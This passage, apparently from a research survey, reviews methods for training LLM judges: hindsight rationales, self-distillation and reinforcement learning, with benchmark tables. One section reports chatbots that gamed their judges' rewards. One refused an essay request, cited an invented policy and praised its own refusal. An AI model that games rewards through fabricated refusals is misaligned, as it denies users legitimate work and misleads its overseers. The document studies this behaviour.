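Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each gold score, as far as the judge can infer it from the input. If the rationale reveals the score from its first sentence, this judge in effect draws a verdict at random from $P(y \mid x)$ and then argues for it. For example, if the judge infers a 70% chance that a solution is wrong, it will argue "wrong" 70% of the time and "right" 30% of the time, so its verdict will be correct with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$. Picking the likelier verdict with no rationale would be correct 70% of the time. A majority vote over many rationales would approach 70% but not exceed it.

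This is an extreme case. A real hindsight rationale usually contains some checks that the judge can learn to do itself, and the harm depends on how much of the rationale relies on knowing the answer.

### Measuring dependence on a visible answer

In reverse chain-of-thought generation, a model receives a question and its answer and writes reasoning that connects them. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the answer shapes that reasoning. The questions came from users of a chatbot comparison site, and each "answer" $a$ was a complete reference response. They used three measures:

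- **Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's content words that reappear in the reasoning. It ignores words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.
- **Trajectory anchoring** is how much more certain the model becomes about each next token when it can see the answer:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, a, r_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

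The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty and is zero when the model is sure of the next token.

- **Probabilistic anchoring** is how far the finished reasoning gives the answer away:

$$1 - \frac{\log p(a \mid x, r)}{\log p(a \mid x)}$$

Values outside the range from 0 to 1 count as 0 or 1. If the reasoning makes the answer certain, the value is 1.

The table puts all three on the same scale, where reasoning written without knowing the answer is near the bottom and the answer itself is near the top.

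| How the model wrote the reasoning | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer visible, no further instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told not to reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Given a stronger warning | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Wrote an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced copying but increased the answer's influence on each next token. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then think of it more. The analogy is untested, since the experiment did not examine the model's internal workings. Still, the result suggests that when developers ask a teacher to write as if it did not know the gold score, the rationale may look more independent without being so.

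Their remedy is to write an outline first. Each step in the outline has a label, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and describes an operation without its result, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the outline. It can see the answer throughout, but the outline gives it something else to follow. In a refined version, a teacher fine-tuned on this format writes the reasoning.

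Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned models on reasoning for 100,000 questions. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-8B on open-ended requests (Arena-Hard), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and competition mathematics (AIME 2025).

| Training data | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Answer visible, no further instruction | 50.8 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
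| Told not to reveal the answer | 51.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Outline first | 56.3 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Outline first, fine-tuned teacher | 59.5 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The refined outlines recovered about 30% of the loss on AIME. Hindsight may not explain all of that loss, because the training questions included few hard math problems and no model in this test was trained on reasoning written without the answer.

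A smaller experiment with 16,000 examples included that control, but only on Arena-Hard. Ordinary reasoning scored 45.2, hindsight reasoning 44.0, and the two outline methods 48.2 and 55.1. With a different teacher, the scores were 37.8, 35.4, 39.6 and 44.0, in the same order. On open-ended requests, hindsight lowered scores by only one or two points, and good outlines more than offset the loss.

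### The same author with and without the solution

A cleaner test of hindsight has the same author write with and without the answer. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, write two sets of 800 correct solutions to mathematics problems. They gave the model only the problem for one set, and the problem with a full worked solution for the other. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set.

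| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Fine-tuned on solutions written unaided | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Fine-tuned on solutions written with the answer in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

The model learned from its own writing in both cases, so a stronger or unfamiliar author cannot explain this damage. Wrong answers cannot explain it either, because every solution was correct.

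Seeing the full solution changed how the model wrote. On 100 problems that it could solve only some of the time, its unaided attempts averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", while its guided attempts averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words. A writer who knows the answer has little reason to try alternatives or look for mistakes, so a student model trained to copy the guided attempts gets little practice at either. Because the guided attempts were also much shorter, this comparison doesn't separate expressing less doubt from showing less working.

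When the model saw only the final solution, without the reasoning behind it, its attempts still averaged 12,036 tokens and 159.8 expressions of doubt, but accuracy rose from 30% to 78%. A gold score reveals less than a final solution does, so a judge's hindsight rationales may also keep a normal style. They would then be hard to spot, because they could read like honest attempts while taking their conclusions from the gold score. Kim and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the attempts made with only the final solution, so their effect on a student is unknown.

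### Judges trained with the verdict in view

Evidence from judges themselves is older and less controlled. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a method in which a model writes rationales and trains on those that reached the correct answer. For problems it got wrong, the model receives the answer as a hint and works backwards from it to write a new rationale.

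One of their judges, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was trained to imitate rationales whose author had been told the verdict. On pairs like those in its training data, it matched the best judge that wrote rationales, which scored 73.9%. On the less familiar RewardBench, it did worse than the original model. A judge trained with the same loss on its own correct rationales, written without being told the verdict, scored 67.4% on the familiar pairs and barely differed from the original model on either test. The first judge had therefore learned something from its training rationales that helped on familiar material but did not carry over to new material.

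Mahan and colleagues suggest that the rationales were too different from what the judge would write itself. Other results in the paper show that this can happen without hindsight. A judge trained on GPT-4's rationales, selected for reaching the correct verdict, scored only 70.5% on RewardBench. When GPT-4 supplied only the first round of rationales and the judge wrote the next two, the judge's score rose from 69.6% to 75.6% and then 78.3%. But a judge that started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama's rationales fell from 77.1% to 63.4% over the same number of rounds. The hindsight judge's poor result could therefore come from the hidden verdict, the unfamiliar text or both.

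Hindsight rationales can also help. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. For the imitation stage, a pretrained model judged sets of responses, and the developers kept the critiques whose scores agreed with the gold labels. The model rarely got the scores right for some inputs, so the developers also collected critiques with the best response named in the prompt, which they call hinted sampling. They noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in these critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

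The table gives the average score across reward-model benchmarks after the first stage.

| Critiques in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1 |
| Hinted only | 67.4 |
| Unhinted only | 68.0 |
| Both | 68.8 |

Hinted critiques helped less than unhinted ones, but adding them to the unhinted critiques still gained 0.8 points, probably because they covered inputs that the model could not judge correctly without a hint. A developer who discards every hindsight rationale would lose those cases.

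### Showing the rationale only to the teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the judge with the reference rationale added to its prompt. The judge writes from the input alone, and the copy corrects it token by token, as in on-policy distillation. RM-OPD used hidden criteria in a similar way, but its teachers were separate specialists.

Suppose the judge has written "The response adds 50 and 33, which". A copy of the judge that has been given the point about the multiples of 6 would assign a higher probability to "counts some numbers twice", so the judge learns a better way to continue its own sentence.

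The information gap remains, because the teacher knows something the judge may be unable to infer. If $z$ is the hidden rationale, the reverse KL loss is lowest at a geometric average over the rationales the teacher might have received:

$$p(v) \propto \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log p_T(v \mid z)\big]\Big)$$

In the earlier example, a solution has, as far as the judge can tell, a 70% chance of being wrong. If the teacher, which sees the rationale, gives the correct verdict a probability of 99%, the compromise puts 86% on "wrong", where a calibrated judge would put 70%. If the judge samples its verdict, it will be correct about 65% of the time, better than the 58% from imitation, but it will be overconfident.

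Self-distillation for writing ordinary responses gives an idea of how much a student gains from a teacher's extra information. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud et al., 2026), the teacher saw a marking rubric that the student did not. Seeing the rubric raised the untrained models' scores on medical questions by 43 to 46 points. After training, students without the rubric had gained 8.8 points on average, about a fifth of the gain from seeing the rubric.

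Rezaei and colleagues found that a teacher's reasoning may also refer to the rubric it was given as a hint, which means nothing to a student that has never seen the rubric. Computing the loss only on the final response raised scores by 2 to 4 points. This fix is harder to apply to a judge, because the reasoning is what the judge needs to learn.

Showing the teacher the rubric as a hint worked 2 to 3 points better than showing it a good sample response. A likely reason is that a rubric lists every criterion, while a single response illustrates only some of them.

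### Where a human reason changes the judge's words

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test for judges. Its hints are the short reasons annotators gave for their preferences in HelpSteer3-Preference. If $s_t$ is the input and the judge's text so far, and $z$ is the annotator's reason, the loss is the reverse KL divergence $D\big(p(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big)$, averaged over the tokens of the judge's own rationale. The parameters of the teacher, which also sees $z$, slowly follow the judge's.

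Hong and colleagues also measured how the reason changes the teacher's certainty at each token:

$$\Delta H_t = H\big(p(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big)$$

Trajectory anchoring averages this same difference over a whole text, but with the answer in place of the annotator's reason. A large positive value means the reason has sharpened the teacher's probabilities. In one example, the reason contained the words "correctly includes", and the teacher gave "Correctness" a probability of 0.97 at a point where the judge was unsure which criterion to name next.

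A large negative value means that the reason has spread the probability over more options. In one example, a judge evaluating a story gave a probability of 0.83 to naming "Originality" next. The annotator had asked for verifiable facts, and the teacher moved probability to several alternatives, including "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

Most of the useful information in an annotator's reason is about which criteria matter, and the words that state those criteria carry a disproportionate share of the loss. In 102 rationales from the 30-billion-parameter judge before training, the words that named and defined criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the loss. The names alone made up 0.4% of the tokens and 11.1% of the loss.

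Hong and colleagues argue that sharpening teaches a judge to memorise one wording, while spreading keeps several suitable criteria available. They therefore drop the 70% of tokens with the highest $\Delta H_t$ in each rationale and train on the rest. In terms of the information gap, this removes the tokens where a hidden reason makes the teacher most certain, and where the judge is most likely to learn unjustified confidence.

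They compared three judges trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. One was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and did not use the annotators' reasons. The table gives percentage accuracy on parts of RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, neither of which was used for training.

| Test | Verdict-only reinforcement learning | Self-distillation | Self-distillation with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
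| Average of the two benchmarks | 80.31 | 80.17 | 82.50 |
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.07 | 76.74 | 80.53 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.79 | 78.53 | 79.16 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 95.59 | 94.45 | 95.63 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.43 | 81.42 | 84.15 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.44 | 87.33 | 88.44 |

Plain self-distillation was no better than reinforcement learning on average. It did better where the choice of criterion matters most and worse on RewardBench 2's mathematics and safety tests. Masking recovered only part of those two losses. In mathematics, the gap was 6.0 points without masking and 3.3 with it, or 11 and 6 of the 183 problems. On RM-Bench, the mathematics scores were almost equal. The reversal is modest, but it fits the idea that an annotator's reason helps a judge choose what to check more than it helps with the checking.

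The choice of which tokens to mask mattered at this size. Masking 70% of tokens at random gave an average of 79.55, and masking those with the lowest $\Delta H_t$ instead of the highest gave 79.23. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the differences were smaller. Plain self-distillation scored 77.70, the proposed mask 79.04 and the reversed mask 78.35, so the sharpening argument may not explain all of the benefit.

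All three judges in the main comparison trained on text they wrote themselves, and none simply imitated the annotators' reasons. The experiment therefore shows what hidden reasons can add to on-policy training, but not how much better self-distillation is than copying the same reasons.

Longer hints did not work better. Hong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write a detailed rubric for each example, and these rubrics were on average 7.7 times as long as the annotator's reason. With the mask, the smaller judge scored 77.65 with rubrics and 79.04 with the short reasons. Hong and colleagues suggest that the rubrics included criteria that did not decide the preference.

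### Turning human critiques into marking criteria

EnGRICH includes the missing imitation baseline, on human critiques from the same HelpSteer3 data. In that system, Li and colleagues use the critiques to reward what the judge writes. An auxiliary model reads a pair of responses and lists the key points that a good critique should cover. A second model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the numbers of each, the critique's quality is

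$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

If the list has four points and the critique matches two, misses one and misstates one, $q$ is 0.57. If the critique left out the misstated point instead, $q$ would be 0.67, so misstating a listed point lowers $q$ more than omitting it. Unlike the score that Li and colleagues use to evaluate finished judges, this reward doesn't penalise claims about points that are not on the list.

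A critique earns 0 if its verdict is wrong and $1 + \lambda q$ if its verdict is correct, where $\lambda$ sets the weight on quality $q$. A well-argued critique with the wrong verdict therefore always earns less than a poorly argued one with the correct verdict.

The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in per cent.

| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
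| None | None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| Rewarding agreement with human critiques and the correct verdict | 12,000 | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| Verdict-only reinforcement learning | 60,000 | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.22 | 70.32 |

Training the smaller judge to imitate human critiques made it slightly worse than it was with no training. Using the same 12,000 critiques to reward the judge's own text beat imitation by 4.5 points for the smaller judge and 1.4 for the larger. This is the most direct comparison of copying human rationales with rewarding a judge for agreeing with them, but the rewarded judge also learned from its mistaken verdicts. The human critiques are also short, so imitation may have taught the judges to reason less.

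EnGRICH's auxiliary model has the same information gap. It learns to list key points from the two responses alone, but its training targets came from people who had already chosen the better response. When Li and colleagues stopped training the auxiliary model after this imitation stage, the larger judge averaged 66.7%, below verdict-only reinforcement learning. The full method continues training the auxiliary model while the judge trains, rewarding lists that rank critiques with correct verdicts above the others. Imitation was a useful starting point, but the gain depended on this further training.

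EnGRICH also gives hints when every critique the judge samples for a pair reaches the wrong verdict. The judge revises one of these critiques after seeing the key points and their marks, but not the gold label, so it can't simply switch its verdict. If the revision reaches the right verdict, the judge trains on it as if it had written the critique without hints. The key points may still reveal which response is preferred. Removing this step lowered the larger judge's average by about one point.

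Rewarding key points made correct verdicts better supported. When GPT-5.5 compared the critiques with human ones, 17.1% of the larger judge's correct verdicts came with an unreliable critique, versus 25.8% without the reward.

### When self-distillation weakens reasoning

Training on the student's own text does not by itself prevent the damage that hindsight solutions caused in fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues also tested self-distillation on about 14,000 mathematics problems, with a fixed teacher that saw the full solution. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023. Reinforcement learning on the same problems raised its AIME score from 54.7 to 56.0 and its AMC score from 89.3 to 91.1. Hiding the reasoning part of the solution from the teacher reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

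The trained models wrote shorter solutions with fewer expressions of doubt. To test whether expressing less doubt contributed to the drop in performance, Kim and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with a penalty on ten words such as "wait" and "perhaps". Performance fell again, though less than with self-distillation. Updating the self-distillation teacher during training made the results worse, probably because the teacher became more confident along with the student and then reinforced the student's confidence.

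The method can still work well on narrow tasks. In earlier work, it improved accuracy and shortened the reasoning on chemistry questions of only six types. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B trained with self-distillation quickly learned to solve sets of up to 128 mathematics problems, but on a set of 512 it fell behind the same model trained with reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues conclude that doubt is unnecessary on familiar, repetitive problems and becomes more useful as problems vary more.

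This is a concern for self-distilled judges because a general-purpose judge receives varied inputs, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge it as a limitation. Their setting was milder in two respects. Their hints were only a sentence or two, while Kim and colleagues' teacher saw a full solution, and their judges were not models trained to reason at length. They also updated the teacher as the student changed, but at a fifth of the rate that Kim and colleagues found harmful. A developer could check for the problem by comparing how often the judge works through a problem itself, or revises an earlier claim, before and after training. A drop in both, together with lower accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics, would suggest that the judge had learned to sound as confident as the teacher without having the information the teacher saw.

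## Rewarding the verdict: reinforcement learning on the judge's own rationales

Reinforcement learning removes reference rationales from training. The judge writes several rationales for each input, and training makes those that end in the correct verdict more likely. The judge therefore learns to score from the kind of rationale it will rely on in use. Judges trained this way have usually beaten judges trained by imitation from the same starting model, though most of the comparisons also changed something else. The main drawback is that a judge rewarded only for its verdicts can learn to give worse reasons for them.

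### One group of four samples

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each input, the judge samples a group of rationales, each followed by a verdict. Sample $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its verdict matches the gold label and 0 if it does not. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

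The result $A_i$ is called the advantage. Suppose the judge compares two programs, and the gold label prefers the second because the first crashes on an empty list.

| What the rationale does | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries an empty list and finds the crash | Second | 1 | +1 |
| Praises the second program's comments | Second | 1 | +1 |
| Finds no fault and prefers the shorter program | First | 0 | −1 |
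| Invents a bug in the second program | First | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. If only the first sample had been correct, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the other three would each have had −0.58. If all four had given the same verdict, every advantage would have been zero, so the judge would have learned nothing from the input.

Training then minimises

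$$L = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \log p(r_i, y_i \mid x)$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. Every token in a sample gets the same advantage. In practice, developers also limit how far one update can move the probabilities, since the samples may come from a copy of the judge that is a few updates old.

This counters drift, because training makes the whole rationale less likely when it goes wrong early and ends in the wrong verdict. It can also correct misplaced trust, but less directly than retraining does. If the scorer assigns 99% probability to a verdict after a mistaken rationale, the opposite verdict almost never appears in the group, so the judge gets little training in reaching a verdict that contradicts its rationale. It may instead learn to write fewer mistaken rationales like that one.

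The table also shows a weakness of the method. The rationale that praised the comments received the same reward as the one that found the crash.

### REAL: rewarding closeness to the gold score

Like cross-entropy, a right-or-wrong reward takes no account of how far a wrong score is from the gold one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, presented at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, reward the judge's expected score for being close:

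$$R(r) = -\big(\bar y(x,r) - y^*\big)^2 + \lambda \log p(y^* \mid x, r)$$

Here $\bar y(x,r)$ is the expected score after rationale $r$. The reward uses the same two components as Chiang and colleagues' scoring loss.

The reward depends on the judge's own parameters, so an update changes both which rationales the judge writes and what each one earns. The product rule gives a term for each:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[R(r)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[R(r)\, \nabla \log p(r \mid x) + \nabla R(r)\big]$$

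The first term trains the judge's rationale writing, and the second trains its scoring. If the gold score is 4 and two sampled rationales lead to expected scores of 3.8 and 2.5, their rewards are −0.04 and −2.25, leaving out the $\lambda$ term. The first term makes the first rationale more likely relative to the second. The second term raises the expected score after both rationales, but its gradient with respect to that score is 7.5 times as large after the second, where the error is 1.5 points instead of 0.2. The second stage of TRACT, Chiang and colleagues' method, contains only this scoring term and ordinary imitation of the judge's rationales, good or bad.

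Zhang and colleagues sample 16 rationales per input, compare each one's reward with the average reward of the other 15, and give the scoring term a weight of 0.01. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B as Pearson correlations averaged over the four test sets that Chiang and colleagues used. Every judge outputs its expected score.

| Training | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Short warm-up only | 0.521 |
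| GPT-4's rationales | 0.556 |
| Short warm-up, then REAL | 0.588 |
| TRACT | 0.632 |
| TRACT, then right-or-wrong reward | 0.641 |
| TRACT, then REAL | 0.679 |

Reinforcement learning that started from a barely trained model beat imitation of GPT-4 but fell well short of TRACT. REAL did best when it started from a finished TRACT judge. Compared with TRACT, this raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.07 on the three test sets that were less familiar to the judge, but lowered it from 0.939 to 0.932 on Feedback Bench, which resembles the training data.

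With the newer Qwen3 models, REAL started from judges trained only on GPT-4's rationales and raised the correlation from 0.619 to 0.670 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.626 to 0.710 at 32 billion. Chiang and colleagues had made a judge worse by continuing supervised training from that point, but REAL's results show that a judge first trained on reference rationales can still improve.

Most of the gain comes from better rationales. With the scoring term switched off, the judge that started from TRACT still reached 0.673, and the one that started from the warm-up reached 0.577. However, the scoring and rationale terms share parameters, so training the judge to write better rationales may also have changed how it scores.

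Closeness matters less than the method's full name, "regression-aware reinforcement learning", suggests. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the judge for how close its single most likely score was to the gold score, the correlation was 0.634, almost the same as TRACT's. When they followed the earlier method JEPO and rewarded only the log-probability of the gold score, which ignores the distance between scores, the correlation was 0.663. The squared error alone gave 0.660. The two successful rewards both use the judge's probabilities rather than one chosen score.

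Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a well-trained judge often reaches the right whole number from every rationale in a group. A reward based on that number is then the same for all of them, while the expected score might be 4.99 after one rationale and 4.70 after another. But their training skips inputs where every sampled score is right. Including those inputs lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.656 in a test with groups of eight. The differences in expected score must therefore help mainly on inputs that the judge sometimes gets wrong.

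### Imitation and reinforcement learning from the same model

Three other projects let us compare the two kinds of training on judges that choose between responses. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a judge on rationales from stronger models and then rewarded it for correct verdicts. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) did the same with only 707 reference rationales, written by DeepSeek-R1. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge with reinforcement learning alone and compared it with a fine-tuned one. The first two rows below give accuracy on RewardBench, and the last gives the F1 score on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 human-labelled comparisons.

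| Judge | Before training | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32 billion parameters | 85.8 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Think-J, 8 billion parameters | 68.8 | 76.5 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| JudgeLRM, 7 billion parameters | 59.8 | 68.0 | 75.1 | Not tested |

Reinforcement learning beat imitation in all three rows, but none of these leads measures the harm from exposure bias.

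In RM-R1, imitation used about 8,700 examples and reinforcement learning used the full dataset, which was several times larger. To use the rest of the data without reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues trained the imitation judge further to give only the answer. This judge writes no rationale, so it cannot have exposure bias. It scored 91.2 on RewardBench, almost level with RM-R1, but did much worse on RMB, another preference benchmark, scoring 65.4 to RM-R1's 73.0.

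Think-J contains the most informative control. Huang and colleagues also trained a judge by imitation on a larger set of correct rationales. It scored 74.8, compared with 83.2 for a judge trained with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect rationales, and 84.1 for one trained with online reinforcement learning. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the three scores were 79.8, 83.3 and 85.3. Most of the gain over imitation therefore came from training against incorrect rationales. Sampling fresh rationales throughout training added one or two points.

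The choice of algorithm mattered more. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 73.2, below the 76.5 it reached by imitating 707 rationales.

The JudgeLRM comparison has a different problem. In the example given for the fine-tuned judge, the output begins "5,5" and the explanation follows. Its scores then depend on no rationale, so reinforcement learning has no mismatch to remove. The comparison instead tests whether reasoning before scoring helps. The two judges did equally well in office software, where only 7% of comparisons seemed to require reasoning, but the reinforcement-learning judge led by 4.5 points in entertainment, where 29% did. Its reward also included extra terms for accurate and suitably decisive scores. Without those terms its F1 score was 70.4, so two-thirds of its lead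 over the fine-tuned judge depended on them.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained its judges on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs as an earlier system, EvalPlanner, which had gone through two rounds of DPO. Across six tests, J1 scored an average of 5.6 points higher than EvalPlanner at 8 billion parameters and 1.8 points higher at 70 billion. Part of this lead may come from the reward, because J1 also trained on both orders of each pair and the reward encouraged the same verdict in each. Its largest lead, 11.8 points for the smaller judge, was on JudgeBench, where a verdict counts only if it is correct in both orders.

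J1 also beat models of the same size trained to imitate 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts. Those models learned general reasoning rather than judging, so they are a poor control.

### What reference rationales add at the start

Training on reference rationales before reinforcement learning improved the final judge in both projects that tried it, by 0.6 points for RM-R1 and 3.3 for Think-J. One reason is that it teaches the judge the output format. A program has to find the verdict in the text before it can reward it, and an untrained judge may not put the verdict where the program looks. In *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search*, a 2025 paper on grading search results, the model often failed to follow the required steps when training began with reinforcement learning. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement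 Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a judge of images and text that first learned its format from a small set of GPT-4o's rationales.

A reward for correct formatting can partly serve this purpose. Huang and colleagues deducted half a point for a badly formatted answer. Without the deduction, their 32-billion-parameter judge's RewardBench score fell from 90.5 to 79.4.

Training on reference rationales can also introduce checks that the judge would rarely try. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the judge writes. If a useful check appears in 1% of its rationales, a group of eight rationales contains it about 8% of the time. If imitation raises that share to 20%, 83% of groups contain it, so training can reinforce it far more often. Chen and colleagues found that when a 14-billion-parameter judge was first trained on reference rationales, its reward rose smoothly during reinforcement learning.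 Without that first stage, the judge learned to reason at greater length, but its reward dropped sharply near the end of training.

One RM-R1 example is about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge trained only by reinforcement learning chose a bare list because it was clear and well organised. RM-R1 made accuracy its most important criterion and chose the other response, judging that "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss" are not typical symptoms. Accuracy is the better criterion, but learning which criteria a teacher uses doesn't give the judge the teacher's knowledge. RM-R1's objection to "vision loss" is doubtful, since sickle-cell disease can damage the eyes.

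Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges trained with and without this first stage. One group learned to imitate the reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before reinforcement learning, and the other had reinforcement learning only. The same model supplied the gold scores, from 0 to 9. The table shows the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

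| Base model | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.859 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.893 | 0.860 |

The reinforcement-learning stage mainly fixed formatting errors. After imitation, 5% to 10% of outputs were malformed, for instance because the judge repeated itself without stopping, and reinforcement learning cut this to under 1%. Most of the judges' other gains seem to have come from imitation, which is evidence against severe exposure bias in these judges. But the conditions were favourable, with about 164,000 training examples and base models that could already reason at length.

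The length of the reference reasoning also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on shorter reasoning from the same teacher (about 200 tokens on average) scored 0.860, no better than reinforcement learning alone.

Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train chatbots. With judges trained only by reinforcement learning, the chatbots earned ever higher rewards from their own judge while the teacher's scores for them fell. With judges that had imitated the teacher's reasoning, the teacher's scores kept rising. But the chatbots' responses weaken this as evidence for reference rationales. Asked for an essay on habits for success, one chatbot refused, cited an invented policy against writing essays and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 or so responses they inspected. The imitating judges had probably inherited the teacher's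 blind spots, so a trick that fooled them also fooled the teacher.

Reference rationales can also do lasting damage. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) reports a case from video question answering, on three benchmarks.

| Training | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| Imitation | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |

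Reinforcement learning recovered little of what the model had lost through imitation. That model was not a judge, and its developers describe such reasoning data as often noisy. Huang and colleagues got a worse judge by selecting the longest rationales than by selecting at random, perhaps because the long ones were mostly about code and mathematics.

### Correct verdicts with worse reasons

A reward based only on the verdict cannot distinguish a careful rationale from a lucky one. Suppose tracing through the code gives the right verdict 80% of the time, and preferring the tidier response gives it 78% of the time. Both habits receive almost the same average reward, so training does little to preserve the careful one.

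Wang and colleagues tested this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the study that split human explanations into separate reasons. They trained two judges from the same model with the same procedure. One earned a reward for the correct verdict only. The other wrote a ranked list of reasons, and its reward also depended on how well they matched the human ones:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{h}\sum_k P_k\, m_k$$

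Here $h$ is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. A language model decides whether two reasons match. Suppose there are three human reasons and the verdict is correct. A judge whose first and third reasons match earns $(1 + \tfrac{2}{3})/3 = 0.56$. If its third and fourth reasons match instead, it earns 0.28. A correct verdict with no matching reason earns nothing, whereas EnGRICH's reward would give it full credit for the verdict.

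The two judges earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts throughout training, but the quality of their reasons, measured by the second factor in the formula, diverged. By the end, the verdict-only judge's reasons scored about 24% lower than the other's. This gap combines a decline in one judge with an improvement in the other. A separate test, which measures the share of human reasons that each judge recovered, shows the two changes separately.

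| Judge | General test set | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Rewarded for the verdict and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Verdict-only training lowered the score by 16% on the general set and by 30% on creative writing. The remedy prevented both declines. Its large gain on the general set should be discounted somewhat, because that set comes from the same source as the training data and the test closely resembles the reward. The gain over the untrained judge was small on creative writing, where different annotators supplied the reasons.

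Another model, DeepSeek-R1, labelled the flaws in each reason. Under the verdict-only reward, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge also made vague claims more often, such as that the code contains a logical error, without locating it. With the combined reward, one-sided praise almost disappeared, and nearly 99% of reasons cited specific evidence.

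Better reasons also came with better verdicts on new material. The 30-billion-parameter judge improved from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues also used each judge to train a chatbot. On a creative-writing benchmark, the chatbot scored 69.1% when its judge had been trained with the combined reward and 62.0% when its judge had been trained with the verdict-only reward. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference that chance could explain.

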